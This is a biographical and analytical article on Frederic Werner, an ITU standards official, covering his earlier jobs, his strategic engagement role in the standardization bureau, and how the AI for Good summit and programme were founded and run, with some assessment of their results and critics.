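# Frederic Werner: his career at the International Telecommunication Union and his role in AI for Good

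## The ITU and Werner's career before he joined it

Frederic Werner, often listed as Fred, is an official at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, based in Geneva. As head of strategic engagement ("chief" in some biographies), he handles communications, membership, partnerships, fundraising and events for the agency's standards staff. He is also Chief of Strategy and Operations of AI for Good, the ITU's programme on uses of artificial intelligence for development, which began in 2017 as a summit he helped create. He was still with the ITU in September 2026, when the journalist Tony Maciulis interviewed him alongside the UN General Assembly for GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026).

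Public information about Werner's earlier career comes mostly from short speaker profiles published by conferences and publishers. Speakers or their employers normally write these, so finding the same claim on several websites adds little evidence for it. A news notice from the EU's cybersecurity agency and an October 2012 report on telecom security are better evidence, because both were written during his years in Brussels and neither was written to promote him.

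### What the ITU does

Governments set up the ITU in 1865 to manage the first international telegraph networks, and it joined the UN system in 1949. Its remit expanded to include telephones, radio and satellites as they came into use. In TBCY's podcast episode *Fred Werner, Head, Strategic Engagement at United Nations’ ITU*, Werner divides the ITU's current work into three activities: allocating radio spectrum, developing international standards, and helping developing countries build up their skills and networks.

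Spectrum comes first because radio signals cross borders. If two neighbouring countries put different services on the same frequency, the services can interfere with each other, so ITU members agree on what each band is used for and coordinate orbital slots for satellites. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, the former US official Fiona Alexander (2026) writes that the 12-member Radio Regulations Board settles disputes over airwaves and space, and that its decisions affect commercial and security infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

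Werner works in the part of the ITU that deals with standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets equipment and services from different makers work together, or lets laboratories test them in the same way. For example, a call to a number with the country code +41 reaches Switzerland from any network in the world because operators everywhere follow the same ITU numbering plan.

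The ITU helps developing countries largely through training, advice and plans for getting people online. By its count, 2.2 billion people, most of them in developing countries, still have no internet connection. The ITU also reports that its online academy had 83,000 learners by 2025 and that its Digital Transformation Centres, which teach digital skills, reached more than 610,000 people between 2022 and 2025.

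This side of the agency connects it to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals and 169 targets that UN member states set for 2030. The goals include health, education, climate and gender equality, and Werner mentions them in nearly everything he says in public. When he explains AI for Good, as he did in Huawei's *To make AI truly inclusive, don’t leave it to the experts*, he starts from the idea that AI can speed up progress on many of them.

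### Members, money and the standards bureau

Companies and universities can join the ITU alongside governments, which the agency describes as unique in the UN system. The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members. In September 2024 it listed these other members as over 800 companies and international or regional organisations and more than 150 academic institutions. Older profiles of Werner give 193 states and some 900 companies.

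Members from outside government join one or more of three sectors: radiocommunication (ITU-R), standardization (ITU-T) and development (ITU-D). In each sector, groups of members called study groups draft international standards or other guidance, each in one technical area. A full Sector Member may take part in every study group in its sector. An Associate pays to join a single study group, at a reduced rate if it is a small firm. Universities pay one fee and may work in all three sectors.

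In *Strategic Engagement*, a set of slides for a 2024 training session, Werner counts 502 members in the ITU's standardization sector, 346 in development and 329 in radiocommunication, plus 172 academic members. The sector figures overlap because one company can belong to several sectors. The slides put revenue from the standardization sector's members at about 8.05 million Swiss francs as of June 2024, compared with 7.3 million for radiocommunication and 1.6 million for development. The standardization sector therefore attracts the most outside members and earns the most from them, which helps explain why its staff include a division for recruitment and publicity.

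Member states, not companies or universities, run the agency. Every four years they meet in a Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body, and elect the Secretary-General, the deputy and the director of each sector's bureau. Civil society groups have a weaker position than companies and universities. *International Telecommunication Union*, by the advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital, rates the ITU as only partly open because these groups face barriers to meaningful participation.

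Each sector has a bureau, a permanent office whose staff support the members' work. Werner made his ITU career in the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB). Its staff organise the process, while the members' engineers and officials draft the standards in study groups. The director is Seizo Onoe of Japan, whom the member states re-elected in Doha in November 2026, Alexander reports. According to Werner's slides, one of the bureau's departments handles the study groups and policy, and another handles tools, meetings, logistics and publications. His own division looks for new topics, experts and members, and promotes the bureau's work to outsiders.

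Werner leads the strategic engagement division of the ITU's standardization bureau, one of the agency's three bureaux, under a director whom the member states elect. His 2024 slides give his first title as "Head, Strategic Engagement, TSB", and TechTarget's *Fred Werner*, a contributor profile in the trade press, also places the division in that bureau. Many accounts shorten this title in a way that makes it sound as though he does the job for the whole agency. Pizzuto's *Frederic Werner talks AI for Good*, an article on the ITU's own site, calls him head of strategic engagement at the ITU.

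### Education and the conformity assessment post

Werner attributes his choice of career to his childhood. In AI Commons' *Frederic Werner*, a first-person profile, he writes that he lived in seven countries on three continents before he finished high school, and that moving so often made networking and storytelling survival skills. He says this led naturally to international relations and communications. He describes his usual role as a "translator" who turns colleagues' technical or business problems into events and communities where people can work on them. This is his own interpretation, but both of the earlier employers he names did need go-betweens.

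The information on Werner's degrees comes from one speaker profile, RegHorizon's *Frederic Werner*. It lists a bachelor's in business and human resources management, with a minor in communications, from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel; an MBA in international business from United Business Institutes; and a technical MBA in telecoms technology from Informa Telecoms. He also holds a certificate from the MIT Sloan School of Management on what AI means for business strategy.

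The earliest job in that profile is head of marketing and communications at the European Organization for Conformity Assessment. Conformity assessment means checking that a product, service or process meets stated requirements, often those in a technical standard. For example, a standard sets out how a fire alarm must respond to smoke, a laboratory tests a sample, and a certification body issues a certificate if the sample passes. When the manufacturer wants to sell the alarm abroad, buyers and authorities there must decide whether to trust a certificate based on tests by a laboratory they have never dealt with. If they refuse, the manufacturer pays for much the same test again in each country. A Luxembourg government report, Portail Qualité (2024), treats conformity assessment as a way of building trust in an economy.

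The organisation (EOTC) dates from April 1990, according to the UIA yearbook entry *European Organisation for Conformity Assessment (EOTC)*. Its main purpose was to get laboratories and certifiers in different countries to accept one another's results. *EOTC recognises Agreement Groups*, a notice on the European Commission's CORDIS website, lists 11 EOTC-endorsed groups that did this. They involved 237 organisations in 23 countries and covered subjects from fire and security equipment to medical devices, welding and pleasure boats. EOTC also gave the Commission technical support where European law required tests.

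According to RegHorizon, Werner led capacity-building projects at EOTC with the European Commission, which strengthened information and communications infrastructure in countries that were candidates to join the EU. Neither UIA nor CORDIS mentions him, and the profile has no dates. Joint work with the Commission fits EOTC's aims, which included agreements with countries outside the Community. The reference to infrastructure fits less well, because EOTC dealt with tests and certificates, and only one of its 11 groups had information technology in its name. A country that wants to join the EU has to adopt the Union's product rules and needs laboratories that can apply them, so the projects may well have involved testing electronic equipment more than building networks. This is a guess that no document from the time confirms or rules out.

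### ETIS and the security benchmark

Werner next worked for ETIS, his last employer before the ITU. ETIS is a Brussels association through which European telecom operators share knowledge. Operators founded it as a non-profit in 1991. In Network X's *ETIS*, an entry for a trade event in October 2026, the association describes a community of operators and suppliers from 24 European countries. Members choose the subjects and meet in working groups and workshops, from which ETIS excludes the media and sales pitches. Otherwise, a security manager, for example, would be unlikely to discuss a recent failure.

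ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted "Mr. Fred Werner, ETIS's Business Development Manager" in a notice about an ETIS delegation's visit to its headquarters in Heraklion, Crete, on 8 and 9 March. ETIS members had already contributed for some years to ENISA's work on the reporting of data incidents, on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and on partnerships between public bodies and companies. Werner praised "an open exchange of information between our experts" and named problems both sides faced, including business continuity, identity management and spam.

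ENISA's notice of the visit gives no year. Udo Helmbrecht welcomed the delegation as executive director, a post he took up in October 2009, so the visit took place in March 2010 at the earliest. By October 2012 Werner was signing as communications and programme director. If that was a promotion from business development manager, as the titles suggest, the visit took place in March of 2010, 2011 or 2012.

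The later title appears under the preface to the October 2012 report, which presents the results of a security benchmark run by TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research. Sixteen operators took part between 2009 and 2012, answering the same questions about how they work so that each could compare its practices with the others'. The benchmark produced a set of 33 security practices for the operators to share.

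Companies have reasons not to share information about their security, so 33 practices may be a better return on three years of work by 16 companies than it seems. An honest answer to a security questionnaire reveals a company's weak points. An attacker could use it to choose a target, a competitor could use it to win over a nervous corporate customer, and a regulator might treat it as grounds for an inquiry. Each operator therefore does best by listening while the others talk, but nobody learns anything if they all do that.

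ETIS had several advantages. Spam and botnets spread between networks, so each operator has a selfish reason to want its neighbours well defended. Many European operators also earn most of their money in different home markets, so a company in Austria loses little by helping one in Portugal. The large groups do compete across borders, however. An outside institute also helps because it can collect the answers and pass on the lessons without any operator having to give its raw data to a rival. Somebody still has to convince each company that the others will contribute as much as it does, and keep them all involved until there are results.

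A communications and programme director would normally do part of that work. The preface shows that Werner spoke for ETIS on the project, but not that he devised the benchmark or recruited the operators. The security expertise came from TNO and the operators' own staff.

RegHorizon says that during these years Werner established a pan-European network of chief information officers and cybersecurity leaders. The documents support a more limited claim, because the network as a whole predates any record of his involvement. ETIS had been bringing operators together since 1991, and ENISA's notice describes security cooperation that was already several years old when Werner's title was business development manager. He may have founded a particular group for senior executives within the association, or enlarged an existing one.

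## His posts at the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau

### When he joined and what his titles mean

Werner moved to the ITU between October 2012, when he signed the preface to the ETIS security report, and September 2016. His speaker profiles do not give start dates, so they do not narrow this range.

The earliest dated record of Werner at the agency is from a conference on the regulation of electronic communications, which the ITU lists as taking place in Budva, Montenegro, on 26 and 27 September 2016. He signed his slides as "Senior Communications Officer" of the standardization bureau, and the conference report, ITU (2016), gives nearly the same title. This post may have been his first at the agency or a promotion.

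In his slides, *Implications of Technical Standardization for Regulation*, Werner warned that technology too often moves faster than policy. He explained which draft standards governments can examine before adoption and encouraged regulators to examine them. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, where members set the direction of the standards sector every four years, was due to decide on ten such drafts a month later. A communications officer at a standards body apparently spends a good deal of time explaining procedure, and very little of this presentation is publicity in the usual sense.

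Werner's next known title is "Head, Strategic Engagement Division", which appears in an undated ITU biography, apparently from September 2019. According to the biography, he was responsible for the bureau's communications and membership. In this new post, he ran a division and had to recruit members as well as explain the bureau's work.

There is good evidence that the later change in Werner's title from "head" to "chief" reflects his unit's change from a division to a department. In ITU usage, a head runs a division and a chief runs a department. A vacancy notice from the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2023), places strategic engagement as a division inside the bureau's policy department, under the deputy to the director. Two years later, Bogdan-Martin (2025), in *Circular letter No. 25/04*, invited applications for "Chief, Strategic Engagement Department", a post that reports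 directly to the director. The following month, ITU's *Vacancy Notice No. 1891P-2025* (2025) advertised for the head of a division within the new department. RegHorizon's profile of Werner uses "Chief of Strategic Engagement" at the top and "Head" in the text, which on its own looks like carelessness or a little inflation.

Werner probably got the job, since the advertised duties closely match the work he was already doing and at least one profile now uses the department-level title, but no announcement confirms his appointment. The ITU accepted outside candidates until 19 March 2025. It asked for at least fifteen years' experience in telecommunications and emerging technologies, and offered a two-year renewable contract at grade D1, a director-level grade in the UN system. On the eve of that year's AI for Good summit, GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (2025)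 still called him "head of strategic engagement", though journalists may use "head" loosely.

The advertised post also includes leading AI for Good, so Werner's two titles, in strategic engagement and AI for Good, may refer to the same job.

### What strategic engagement involves

Companies can choose whether to join the ITU's standardization sector. Those that join pay a fee and also pay their own engineers to attend meetings that may go on for years. A company could instead send its engineers to another standards body, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, or simply build products to standards that its competitors wrote. The ITU therefore has to persuade companies that helping to write its standards is worth the expense.

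If too few companies accept that argument, the bureau's staff cannot make up for their absence by writing the standards themselves. A group without the leading engineers in a field may write a poor standard, and manufacturers that had no part in writing it have less reason to follow it.

Membership also brings in revenue, which averaged roughly 16,000 Swiss francs per member of the standardization sector and about 2,700 francs per academic member, based on Werner's 2024 figures. Werner notes in *Overview of ITU Standardization Sector (ITU-T) Activities* that companies of any size in developing countries can pay reduced fees.

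The standardization sector gained a net 125 members between 2016 and 2024, compared with 45 for radiocommunication and 18 for development. Werner worked at the bureau throughout that period, and his job included recruitment in at least the later years. His division can reasonably claim some credit, though nobody can say how much. Carmakers, payment companies and games firms all came to depend more on networks in those years, and some would have joined without encouragement.

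World AI Festival Cannes, in a speaker profile for its February 2024 event, lists the duties of the job:

- **Communications and digital marketing.** The team handles the press, social media and branding, and produces a newsletter, short animations about individual standards and profiles of members.
- **Membership and business development.** Staff look for companies in industries new to the ITU and try to keep existing members from leaving.
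- **Analytics.** This includes market research and, at events, data in real time.
- **Fundraising.** The department negotiates sponsorships and partnerships, mostly for events and programmes that membership fees do not cover in full.
- **Community building and event design.** Staff plan conferences and online meetings and match participants who might work together.
- **Trials of AI tools.** Werner's slides mention avatars, generated text, images and video, and AI-based assessments of teams, but give no results.

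One of these items contains a guess: the sources describe the sponsorship work but not how the costs divide between sponsors and members.

Under ITU's job description, *Chief, Strategic Engagement Department*, the chief also supervises the *ITU Journal* (a research periodical) and the programme for universities, draws up the budget for AI for Good, and speaks to the media. The listed duties don't include drafting standards or running study groups. The bureau's deputy director heads the department that supports the study groups, according to ITU's staff biography *Bilel JAMOUSSI*.

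### From an open workshop to a standard

According to Werner's slides, new members usually start with open events, then move to focus groups and then to study groups. An idea for a standard can follow the same path.

1. The ITU holds a workshop, open to anyone, on a new technology or problem. Participants compare experiences and find out whether others have the same difficulty.
2. A focus group takes up the subject. Non-members can join. The group collects examples of use, checks which standards already exist, identifies gaps and writes down what a new standard would have to achieve. It cannot adopt one.
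3. The focus group passes its reports to a study group, whose members turn the usable parts into draft standards. An outside company that wants to keep shaping the text now has a reason to join and pay.
4. The members adopt the standard, which the ITU calls a Recommendation. Most go through a fast-track procedure. A slower one applies where a draft has implications for policy or regulation: the ITU translates the text into the six UN languages and formally consults all member states.

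In 2016, according to Werner's Budva slides, ITU members approved 200 to 300 standards a year and had more than 4,000 in use. ITU (2025) gives a total of over 470 AI standards "either published or in development". Drafts can make up most of such a total. For example, in slides from a 2024 ITU keynote, Werner counted 13 approved standards and 54 under development in the multimedia study group's AI work.

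The same keynote describes a case in which the whole route worked. Between 2018 and 2020, a focus group on machine learning for 5G and future networks analysed more than 30 possible uses and sorted the requirements from critical to useful. Its work led to standard Y.3172, which sets out a common architecture for machine learning in a network. Operators and suppliers can use it to describe where data enters, where a model runs and what acts on its output. Later standards covered handling data, rating how intelligent a network is, and "sandboxes", where an operator can test a model without risk to the live network.

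### The AI for Health focus group

The ITU ran a focus group on AI for health with the World Health Organization. Werner discussed it in his Huawei interview, asking the reader to imagine running a hospital and having to choose among hundreds or thousands of AI applications. He said that in the past there was no single way to compare them.

Suppose two developers each claim that their app recognises skin cancer with 95% accuracy. One tested it on sharp photographs from a specialist clinic, and the other on phone pictures of patients with many different skin tones. The second result is far more impressive, though the percentages are the same. To compare the apps fairly, a tester would run both on the same images, which neither developer had seen, and score them by the same rules. The tester would also report results separately for different groups of patients, since a good average can hide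 poor performance for some groups.

According to Werner, the group created a system for testing such algorithms so that buyers could make informed decisions. He did not say how many algorithms had gone through it or whether any hospital had used the results to choose one. The focus group has since closed, and a Global Initiative on AI for Health now works on the subject. ITU (2025) reports that by November 2025 the initiative had restructured, adopted a roadmap, and was promoting standardized guidelines, cooperation between sectors and wider participation. This work is useful, but it does not yet amount to a test that a hospital can rely on, and the ITU's summary of the initiative does not mention one in use.

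The comparison with 5G suggests why. Network operators and equipment makers already belonged to the ITU and could write a standard for systems they build and run themselves. A medical test needs patient data, which hospitals have good reasons to guard, and it matters little unless health authorities and buyers accept the results. The ITU can bring these groups together, but most of them are accountable to other organizations.

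### The 2026 focus group on AI agents

Most recently, ITU (2026) announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI at the AI for Good summit on 9 July 2026. Agentic AI refers to programs that act with some independence to carry out tasks for a person.

If an agent tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline needs to know whose agent it is and how much that person has allowed it to spend. Even then, the airline cannot tell whether the agent will follow its instructions. The ITU therefore argues that identity alone is not enough, and that the group must also ask under what conditions others should trust an agent to act. The ITU's list of dangers includes identity spoofing, where one agent poses as another, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

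Much of the preparation took place in Study Group 17, the members' group for security standards. In April 2026 it created a new work stream on the security of AI, according to ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a note to the IETF. On 2 June it held an open workshop in Geneva, which ITU's *Global interoperability for trust management of digital identity for humans and agents* describes as a way to identify problems and agree on requirements. The study group approved the focus group at its meeting of 1 to 10 June. Because the decision came so soon after the workshop, members had presumably begun planning the group beforehand, so the steps overlap more in practice than on Werner's slides.

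*New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (Davison, 2026) lists the group's intended outputs, including common definitions, reference designs for identity and trust, and benchmarks for checking agents continuously. Debora Comparin, of the French technology company Thales, and Amir Banifatemi co-chair the group. It planned its first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027. The ITU says anyone from a member country can join for free.

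The machine-learning work for 5G took about two years. At that pace, a group that first met in November 2026 would finish in late 2028, when agents may work quite differently. Adoption could add to the delay. In 2016, half of Study Group 17's work streams, including the one on identity management, used the slower procedure by default because security touches on national interests. If that default still applies, standards for agents' identities will need formal consultation with governments. Constantin (2026), in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, points out that the ITU has started with a focus group rather than a rulebook and does not enforce its standards.

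Davison quotes the co-chairs, Study Group 17 chair Arnaud Taddei, the bureau's director and the Secretary-General, but not Werner. Werner's department contributes through the AI for Good summit. Taddei said the study group would meet partners there who might want to join, and bringing such people to Geneva is Werner's job.

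## How AI for Good was founded and what he does there

### Competing accounts of the founding

The ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize contests for new technology, organised the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. The ITU had announced the summit that March, with UNICEF, UNESCO and other UN bodies as partners (ITU, 2017). According to AI for Good's *About us*, more than 400 people came, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li.

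The ITU and XPRIZE give similar accounts of their institutions' roles in founding the summit. AI for Good traces the "spark" of the summit to the ITU's work with a $5 million contest that XPRIZE was running with IBM for teams that used AI on problems such as malaria and depression. In a statement on the ITU's website, apparently from 2019, XPRIZE says the partnership began three years earlier and that the two organisations created the summit together.

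It is much harder to establish which individuals had the idea. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit 2017*, an unsigned first-person account, says that leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU met in early 2016 and laid the foundations. The account is probably by Amir Banifatemi, who led the AI prize at XPRIZE and now co-chairs the ITU's focus group on AI agents.

IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good* gives more of the credit to Stephen Ibaraki, a Canadian investor and writer. Ibaraki met the ITU in May 2016 to talk about AI and the SDGs, and later introduced the XPRIZE team to the agency. The article's author was a partner in Ibaraki's investment business, and Ibaraki wrote for the same outlet, so the source is friendly to him. Its account is also hard to reconcile with the XPRIZE version. If the leaders had already met in early 2016, they didn't need an introduction after May, though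 either account could easily be off by a few months.

Neil Sahota, who worked on IBM's Watson system at the time, gives a third version. In a 2023 podcast interview with IoT For All, he said he was one of the people who came up with the idea in "a little conversation and reception after one of the UN events". He added that the idea was to do the initiative "with Fred and everybody else", so it is unclear whether Werner took part in that conversation or only in the work that followed. Werner, who was on the same podcast, did not correct him or give his own version.

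Sahota did not name the event, but the evening of 26 October 2016 fits. The ITU held talks on AI that day at its standards assembly in Hammamet, Tunisia. The ITU's programme lists Sahota as a speaker, ITU's *Artificial Intelligence Talks* (2016) names Ibaraki as the moderator, and Telecom Review reports a gala reception that evening. If this was the occasion, XPRIZE and the ITU had probably been in contact for some months, and the conversation may have turned an existing partnership into a plan for a summit, which the ITU announced five months later.

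Reinhard Scholl, then deputy director of the standardization bureau, also has a strong claim to being a founder. IVECF's speaker profile, *Mr. Reinhard Scholl*, describes him as a co-founder of AI for Good and its managing director from 2017 to 2023. ITU's undated summit page, *Steering Committee*, lists Scholl, Banifatemi and Ibaraki.

### Werner's share, and his two hats

World AI Cannes calls Werner "one of the creators" of the summit, and TechTarget calls him "instrumental in the creation". GZERO Media called him a "co-founder" in 2025, but its *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026) used "co-creator", the word in his ITU biography. These descriptions are probably versions of the same claim.

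The best evidence for it comes from XPRIZE, the ITU's partner. The AI Commons account lists Werner second, right after Scholl, among a handful of people thanked for "amazing planning moments". The writer had worked for XPRIZE and had little reason to promote one of the ITU's communications officers. Ayda Dabiri, who has been on the AI for Good team since 2017, is also on the list, which suggests that these people did the organising.

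Werner does not appear on the steering committee page, though its wording allows for other members. He is also missing from the agenda in ITU's 2017 programme, *AI for Good Global Summit*, which has Ibaraki opening the first morning and Sahota speaking on the last day. Organisers don't need to speak at their own events, so his absence from the agenda is only slight evidence against his involvement.

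It is therefore fair to call Werner a "co-creator" if that means he belonged to the small team that planned the first summit, but "co-founder" suggests more than the evidence shows. None of the accounts credits him with the original idea, and a communications officer could not have committed the agency to it. That decision belonged to people such as Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, and Chaesub Lee, then director of the standardization bureau, both of whom IT World Canada thanks for their leadership.

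In the IoT For All interview, Werner said he has two jobs, one in standards and one in AI for Good. The two overlap. His bureau was looking for members in new industries, but most AI companies didn't need radio spectrum and had no reason to join a study group. A summit with famous speakers gave them a reason to come to Geneva.

A summit also needs invitations, sponsors and press coverage, all close to the work Werner already did. The bureau's deputy director was on the steering committee, so Werner's own office was already involved in the project. He would have been an obvious person to ask, although this is an inference from job titles and dates.

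Werner has since risen in the programme. In mid-2023 the podcast's host introduced him as its "Executive Producer". By February 2024, when Scholl was no longer managing director, Werner was Chief of Strategy and Operations. The ITU's team page now lists him as "Chief, Strategic Engagement Department & AI for Good", a post that combines his two roles.

### The summit and the robot press conference

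At the first summit, participants heard speeches and also split into groups on subjects such as hunger, disaster relief and education. UN agencies led most of the groups, and each group reported its proposals to the full meeting. XPRIZE led one called "KPI for Success" (key performance indicators are the numbers an organisation uses to judge its own work). The closing session was meant to propose projects that would "support and monitor" practical uses of AI, so the organisers were thinking about measurement from the beginning.

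The summit has since also become a trade fair and a public festival. More than 10,000 delegates attended from 7 to 10 July 2026, according to 王 and 马's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *AI造福人类全球峰会聚焦实际应用* (2026). That is about 25 times the attendance in 2017. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva as countries debate global* (2026) reports a visitor record. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) gives a larger figure of 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but this includes a separate UN conference held that week.

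The 2026 summit had two main stages, one for technology still in development and one for applications already in use in medicine, farming, education and climate work. Chinese exhibitors brought household robots, a video generator and plans for a constellation of computing satellites, and China's weather service presented an early-warning system. Governments, companies and researchers bring speakers, products and money, and leave with contacts, publicity and sometimes a joint project. Later results, such as a hospital buying software from a supplier it met in Geneva a year earlier, are much harder to trace than attendance is to count.

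The humanoid robots at the July 2023 summit illustrate how Werner designs an event. The ITU had started an online series about useful robots during the pandemic, and its popularity surprised the team. About five weeks before the summit, Werner told IoT For All that some 55 robots were coming, nine of them humanoid, and that the event would include what he called the world's first press conference with humanoid robots. "Don't ask me how that's gonna go, that's an experiment," he said. He did not mind much whether it succeeded, because either result would start a discussion about why.

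Holding a press conference with robots was a good way to get attention, because reporters already know how to cover one and a talking robot makes a better picture than a panel on technical standards. But it was a weak demonstration of what robots can do for the SDGs. The audience cannot easily tell whether an answer comes from a language model, a script or a human operator, and a fluent answer is not evidence that the robot could help in a flood or lift a patient.

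Artists have been part of the summit since at least 2019. World Radio Switzerland's *The AI for Good Global Summit at Palexpo (7-10 July)* (2026), a radio preview with Werner as the guest, described plans for robot showcases, robotic performances, and AI-generated music and film, with the musicians will.i.am and John Legend also taking part. In the 2023 interview, Sahota called Werner "a very accomplished drummer" and urged listeners to press him to play a set.

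### The year-round programme

AI for Good moved online in March 2020, when the pandemic made an in-person summit impossible, and it kept the online sessions afterwards. Experts and UN staff give talks and workshops, and the programme keeps the recordings. In 2023 Werner said there were about 150 events a year. He told Huawei that they reached thousands of people in 183 countries.

The ITU launched the online community in 2022 on a free platform called the Neural Network, which holds AI for Good's original material since 2017 and uses AI to connect people with shared interests. The About us page counts 37,000 "active contributors". Cartwright, in *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, gives 55,000 "members" in 2026, and Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, gives more than 60,000 by July. If all three figures count the same thing, the community grew by over 60% in less than two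 years. However, "active contributor" sounds stricter than "member", so some of the growth may come from a change of definition. The number of people who found a collaborator there would be a better measure of the platform's value.

The startup competition, the Innovation Factory, accepts companies that already have an AI product relevant to the SDGs. According to AI for Good's *Innovation Factory*, the startups pitch in monthly sessions for different regions and industries, and the finalists present to investors at the summit. Startups can gain mentoring, publicity and introductions to funders. Werner argues for the contest on the grounds that these products exist now, "not in five years". To learn whether the contest helped, somebody would have to compare the finalists' later funding and customers with those of similar companies that narrowly missed the final.

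Machine learning challenges address problems that no product yet solves. An organisation supplies a problem and usually some data, and anyone can submit a model. The subjects have included 5G networks, satellite images and TinyML (machine learning on very small, cheap devices). Werner's favourite example addresses the shortage of weather stations in Africa, which he says has fewer in total than Germany. Small devices that recognise the sound of rain could fill some of the gaps at much lower cost.

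These challenges are the easiest of the programme's activities to measure, because organisers of such contests normally score every entry on data that the competitors have not seen. A high score doesn't mean that anyone, such as a clinic, uses the model. In her speech, Bogdan-Martin named one winner, Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who built a language model for health questionnaires. Adegoke also made a speech recognition system for Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices. The ITU ran that challenge with Zindi, a platform for data science contests.

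The AI Skills Coalition gathers courses from other organisations in one place. In July 2026 it had 70 partners and more than 200 courses in 13 languages. Cartwright says the audiences range from schoolchildren to diplomats. These figures don't show how many people finish a course or what they can do afterwards. There is also a robotics contest for young people, which has involved students in more than 50 countries since 2024.

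Werner shares this work with colleagues. According to the biographies on the About us page, Thomas Basikolo coordinates the machine learning work from another department, which supports the study groups. Venkatesen Mauree, whose division is in Werner's department, leads the skills work, and Guillem Martinez Roura is the officer for AI and robotics. Cartwright, writing on the programme's own site, calls Werner the summit's "driving force". That may be true of the event, but many colleagues also work on the programme.

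### The 2026 commission and the AI for Good Lab

The ITU added two bodies to the programme in the summer of 2026. The first was the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair (Davison, 2026, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission*). The commission has more than 40 founding members, including heads of state, company executives and heads of UN agencies, and planned its first meeting for the July summit.

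The commission's stated aims are to strengthen trust in AI, widen access to it and find practical ways to use it. The ITU modelled it on an earlier broadband commission, run with UNESCO, that promoted internet access as a goal for governments. Such a body can get a minister's attention far more easily than a department in Geneva. It cannot make its members pay for anything or change their policies, so its effect depends largely on what they do in their own countries.

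On 28 July, AI for Good (2026) announced the AI for Good Lab, which aims to help developing economies expand their use of responsible AI. The lab is part of the AI for Good Impact Initiative, through which the ITU tries to move from discussing projects to carrying them out.

The commission appears to be the Secretary-General's project, and Davison does not mention Werner in connection with it. Werner's link to the lab is closer but indirect. Mauree, who leads the Impact Initiative, and Yapeng Wang, its secretary, both work in the department Werner heads. Werner's own documented role in 2026 is mostly public. He previewed the summit on Swiss radio in May and gave GZERO Media an interview at the summit in July.

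In 2025 the ITU organised a governance dialogue for ministers at the summit, with 53 other UN partners. In 2026 the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has a UN mandate, took place just before the summit, and the ITU coordinated it with UNESCO. Governments now have a separate meeting for negotiations, which should leave Werner's team freer to concentrate on exhibitors, startups and the public.

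### Criticism and the organisers' replies

Werner told IoT For All that the programme is "more than just a talk shop" and pointed to the focus groups, the startups and the machine learning challenges as its "action arm". His comments address the most common doubt about such events, that they generate attention and little else. According to 王 and 马, Bogdan-Martin made a similar point when she closed the 2026 summit, saying that the agenda showed AI governance moving from discussion to practical, human-centred action.

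Both replies list activities, and the published figures mostly do the same. The numbers of delegates, courses and members show that people are interested, but not that a farmer harvested more or a patient got an earlier diagnosis. The standard for machine learning in networks is stronger evidence because companies can build equipment to it, but the ITU was setting telecom standards long before AI for Good.

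Some supporters have made much bigger claims. Buzzsprout's profile *Neil Sahota* credits AI for Good with over 500 projects "impacting more than 1.4 billion people". That is about one person in six worldwide, or an average of 2.8 million people per project. The total could be that high if it includes everyone who lives in a country with a project or uses a network built to a standard, but then "impacting" means very little. IT World Canada made a similar claim in June 2017, the month the first summit ended, when it wrote that the summit was "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion", or nearly everyone alive.

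Another concern is dependence on companies. The first summit had corporate sponsors, and the ITU's partnerships manager now offers businesses the chance to "be seen supporting the leading UN platform". Speakers on the ITU's list for 2025 included executives from Salesforce, Amazon, Sony AI and Alibaba, alongside academics and campaigners. One was Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, who was co-chairing the commission a year later. Salesforce sells AI agents, the subject of the ITU's 2026 focus group. Co-chairing the commission gives Benioff unusual access to the people who run the agency, but it gives Salesforce no direct control over standards, because the commission does not write them.

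The organisers see company involvement as a strength. In Davison's report, Bogdan-Martin argues that no single organisation can make AI serve everyone. Werner says he wants as many voices as possible, including industry, universities, governments, charities and artists. They have a point, because a summit about practical AI would have little to show without the companies that build it. The risk depends on how much of the budget sponsors cover and whether they have any say in who speaks. Werner has a direct interest in both questions because his department raises the money and designs the event.

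Björn Ulvaeus, the ABBA songwriter and president of CISAC, an international body for authors' and composers' societies, challenged the summit from its own stage. He said the event's title contained the question "Good for whom?" He considers a technology good when the people whose work made it possible consent to it and share in what it creates. AI for Good has published these remarks among the testimonials on its website.

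When asked what counts as good, Werner usually points to the SDGs, because every UN member state has agreed to them. The goals are a sensible guide to whether a clean water project deserves support, but they offer little help in deciding whether a company should pay a songwriter before it trains a model on her songs. In 2023 Werner acknowledged the disputes over intellectual property and said that watching artists use AI on stage could move the discussion along. Ulvaeus, however, was speaking for people who may never have been asked, unlike the artists on stage, who have already chosen to work with the technology.

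## What he says about AI's benefits, risks and governance

Werner speaks about AI as an official of an agency that answers to its member states, including the United States and China, and takes money from companies. That makes it much easier for him to call for guardrails than to name a government or company that lacks them. His interviewers have also been friendly. Huawei, a telecom equipment maker, published one of the longer interviews. GZERO Media produces its summit series in partnership with Microsoft, and two of the articles appeared on AI for Good's own website.

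### The SDGs as a guide to what is good

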